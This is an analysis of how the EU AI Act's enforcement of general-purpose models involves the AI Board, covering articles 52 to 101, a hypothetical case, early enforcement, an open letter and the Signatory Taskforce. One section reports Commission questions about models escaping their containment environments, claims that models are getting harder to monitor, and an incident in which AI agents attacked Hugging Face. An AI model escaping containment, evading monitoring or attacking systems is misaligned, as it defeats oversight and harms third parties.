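Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, and it does most of this work through the AI Office. The Office must keep the Board informed at several stages of a case, but it must consult the Board only before evaluating a model.

### The Board's place at each step

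The table shows the Board's position under the AI Act as amended in July 2026.

| Step | Article | The Board's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission designates a model as having systemic risk | 52 | Absent |
| The Commission holds exclusive powers and entrusts the work to the AI Office | 88 | Absent |
| The Scientific Panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert | 90 | Informed before the Commission acts on the alert |
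| The Commission requests documents or information | 91 | Informed |
| The AI Office evaluates a model | 92 | Consulted beforehand |
| The Commission requests measures, up to withdrawal or recall | 93 | Informed |
| The Commission imposes a fine | 101 | Informed where appropriate |

The Digital Omnibus did not amend any of these seven articles, so the Board's role is the same as in the original Act. "Absent" means that the article gives the Board no task, but Article 66 still lets the Board advise on how the Commission enforces these rules.

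Designation determines whether a provider has the additional duties in Article 55. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. Article 52 does not require the Commission to tell the Board about a designation, although the Board can give an opinion if a qualified alert led to the designation.

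The Scientific Panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers, but only "after having informed the Board" (Article 90, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office must also inform the Board of "any measure" under Articles 91 to 94.

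Article 90 puts both duties in its paragraph on alerts, so it is unclear whether the Office must also report measures to the Board when it starts a case without an alert. The words "any measure" suggest that it must. If the Office does not have to, it could send information requests on its own initiative without telling the Board. Article 90 also sets no deadline for reporting a measure, so governments could learn of a request or a withdrawal only after it has happened.

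### Consultation before an evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model "after consulting the Board", either to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information the Office has collected is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

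This duty to consult does not depend on an alert. However, the article does not give the Board a minimum time to respond, require a vote or oblige the Office to explain why it rejected the Board's advice. Its wording is also weaker than that for codes of practice, where the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The article also does not specify whether the Office must consult the full Board or only its GPAI Steering Group. This could matter in an urgent case, since the full Board meets about once every three months.

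The AI Office can reject the Board's advice, but it is legally required to consult the Board before evaluating a model. EU courts generally treat compulsory consultation as an essential procedural requirement, so a provider could probably challenge an evaluation if the Office had skipped this step. This gives the Office a practical reason to consult the Board properly.

The Board's role is weaker when the Commission requests changes to a model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office will already have consulted the Board about that evaluation, but not about the measure itself. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a model is restricted, withdrawn or recalled, so in principle the Commission could order a provider to take a model off the EU market without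 ever consulting the Board.

National authorities have stronger rights when the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model. The 2026 amendment requires the Office to notify the relevant national authority before it restricts or withdraws such a system. The Office must also copy its information requests to the authority in the provider's country. If a national authority asks it to investigate, the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. The Board has no equivalent rights when the Office supervises models.

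The Commission must adopt implementing acts on how evaluations work and how it selects independent experts, and a committee of national representatives votes on the drafts. Member States therefore have more influence over the rules for all evaluations than over the decision to evaluate a particular model.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose the Scientific Panel suspects that a new model can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that controls electricity grids. The provider has signed the Code and has already sent the AI Office a safety report that describes the risk as acceptable. Each step in this invented case follows the Act.

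1. **The alert.** The Panel sends its alert to the AI Office, which informs the Board before the Commission uses its powers. The Board learns that the alert exists, but the Act does not specify how much of it the Office must share. Member States can send the Board their views, including evidence of attacks on their own grids, and the Board can give the Commission an opinion.

2. **The information request.** The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission then asks for its test results and the reasoning behind its risk assessment. The Office informs the Board of the request but does not need its advice on the questions.

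3. **The evaluation.** The provider's answers do not show whether its safeguards work, so the Office wants to test the model itself. It must now consult the Board. If most members want to give the provider more time, the Office can still proceed. If they want an evaluation and the Office decides against one, they cannot force it to act.

4. **The measures.** The tests raise serious concern, and the Commission asks the provider to restrict the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Office informs the Board of the measure.

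5. **The fine.** If the provider refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission passes information about the fine to the Board where appropriate.

The Board has the most influence in the first and third steps, when it may know something the Office does not. For example, a national cybersecurity agency could have evidence that the model has already helped attackers. That evidence could change how the evaluation is designed, even though the Board's opinion does not bind the Office.

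### How national experience reaches the AI Office

National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on general-purpose models, so they may notice a fault in a model before the AI Office does. If a recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly, a single authority may think the fault is only in the tool. The model is a more likely cause if authorities in several countries find the same fault in different tools that use it.

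They can make that comparison in the Board's meetings and in its standing sub-group of market surveillance authorities. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the Commission should support this sub-group with market evaluations and studies. The AI Office attends Board meetings, so it can hear about a pattern without waiting for a formal opinion.

Under Article 88, authorities can also go directly to the Commission and ask it to use its powers over a model when they need this for their own work. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. These routes suit specific requests about a single case, whereas the Board is more useful for problems that appear in several countries.

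National authorities probably have little to report so far, because the main obligations for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some countries have also been slow to set up their authorities. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, effective enforcement depends partly on Member States designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

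### The first months of enforcement

In the year before its powers took effect, the AI Office concentrated on helping providers and discussing technical compliance with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It then moved quickly to formal enforcement, sending its first information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

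The Board met on 17 September, just over three weeks after the requests. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), the agenda included the Commission's enforcement activities. The Commission also presented new capabilities of the most advanced models and some recent incidents, and the Board discussed the need for better tools to evaluate and control risks. Members heard about a plan for EU infrastructure to test these models' cybersecurity capabilities. The Watcher Post does not report any advice from the Board on the August requests.

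In November, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It asked how often models had escaped the environments meant to contain them, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. EU officials have cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

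The Scientific Panel helped write these questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Panel contributed after a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. This account does not call the contribution a qualified alert or mention the Board. The Panel's influence on this investigation is easier to see than the Board's, although the Panel's members had been in post for only about five months and the Board has been meeting since 2024.

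On 18 November, the Board reviewed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and heard from the Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about how the two bodies could work together. This contact could be useful because the experts can explain a technical concern to governments before the AI Office asks the Board about an evaluation. National representatives also described their work on market surveillance and prohibited AI practices. The European Commission does not mention a decision or opinion from the Board on the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

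The published accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention the AI Office consulting the Board on an evaluation. This is not surprising so early in enforcement, since the Office would normally study the companies' answers before deciding whether to test a model. So far, the public evidence shows only that the Board receives information and discusses it. How the Office handles its duty to consult the Board will become clear only when it wants to carry out an evaluation.

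### The open letter of November 2026

Some campaigners want the Commission to reach that stage. In an open letter to the European Council, which brings together EU heads of state or government, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers as needed, including evaluations, market removal and fines.

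The letter's supporters argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026, as new models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and argue that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

This is a good argument for evaluations in particular, because they let the AI Office check the account a provider gives of its model in response to an information request. It is not an argument for a withdrawal or a fine after every incident, since the Commission needs evidence about each model before it can justify either.

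The letter's supporters wrote to national leaders, whose governments can act on both demands. Governments can recommend an evaluation through the Board, without waiting for the AI Office to ask, and can help fund the staff and equipment for it through the EU budget. The 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources for enforcement, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

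### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also discusses the rules with signatories of the Code in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 July about how to carry out specific measures. The Office explained how companies could study how people use a model after its release to improve their risk assessments. It also reviewed what signatories must tell rights holders about their web crawlers, the programs that collect training data.

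Another topic was "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which cover cases where a company considers developing more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

CADE Project mentions the signatories and the AI Office as participants in the Taskforce, but not the Board. The Board does not appear to have a formal place in it, although the Office can report on the Taskforce's discussions at Board meetings.

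It makes sense for companies to discuss technical details directly with their supervisor, and most of these discussions probably do not need to involve 27 governments. Marginal-risk clauses are different because they affect how much danger the public must accept when companies compete. If the Office and signatories use the Taskforce to settle what these clauses mean, the Board may learn of an interpretation only after companies have begun to rely on it. The Board's duty to help monitor the Code gives it good reason to ask the Taskforce for regular reports.

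### Central enforcement and the role of governments

The European Parliament and Council justify central supervision mainly on grounds of coherence and effectiveness. They used this argument in 2026 when they extended the AI Office's authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models. They also want the Office to have enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". Few public bodies have people who can test the most advanced models, and 27 national teams would have to compete for those people. With a single supervisor, providers also avoid facing 27 interpretations of the same duty.

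Delays at national level strengthen this case. The two institutions acknowledge that the Act was harder to apply because national authorities prepared late. If those authorities had also been responsible for the most advanced models, some countries might have had no working supervisor when the powers took effect.

The same regulation also gives a reason to involve national authorities. The European Parliament and Council left some AI systems to them, particularly where a specialised supervisor already exists, as in finance. These supervisors know how people use AI in their sector and what damage a fault can cause. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the overall arrangement as a "hybrid enforcement model", with the Board among the bodies that assist. A model's effects often appear first in the systems that national authorities supervise.

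According to the Board's minutes of March 2025, several governments had already asked for more consultation on the Code and the Commission's guidelines. Their request did not concern enforcement, but the case for consultation is at least as strong for a decision to remove a model that companies and public services across the EU use.

The case for central investigation is stronger, because testing a model requires scarce skills and the results are relevant in every country. This argument is less persuasive as a reason for consulting governments before evaluating a model but not before withdrawing one. The EU could require the Commission to consult the Board before withdrawing a model, except in emergencies, and still leave the final decision to the Commission.
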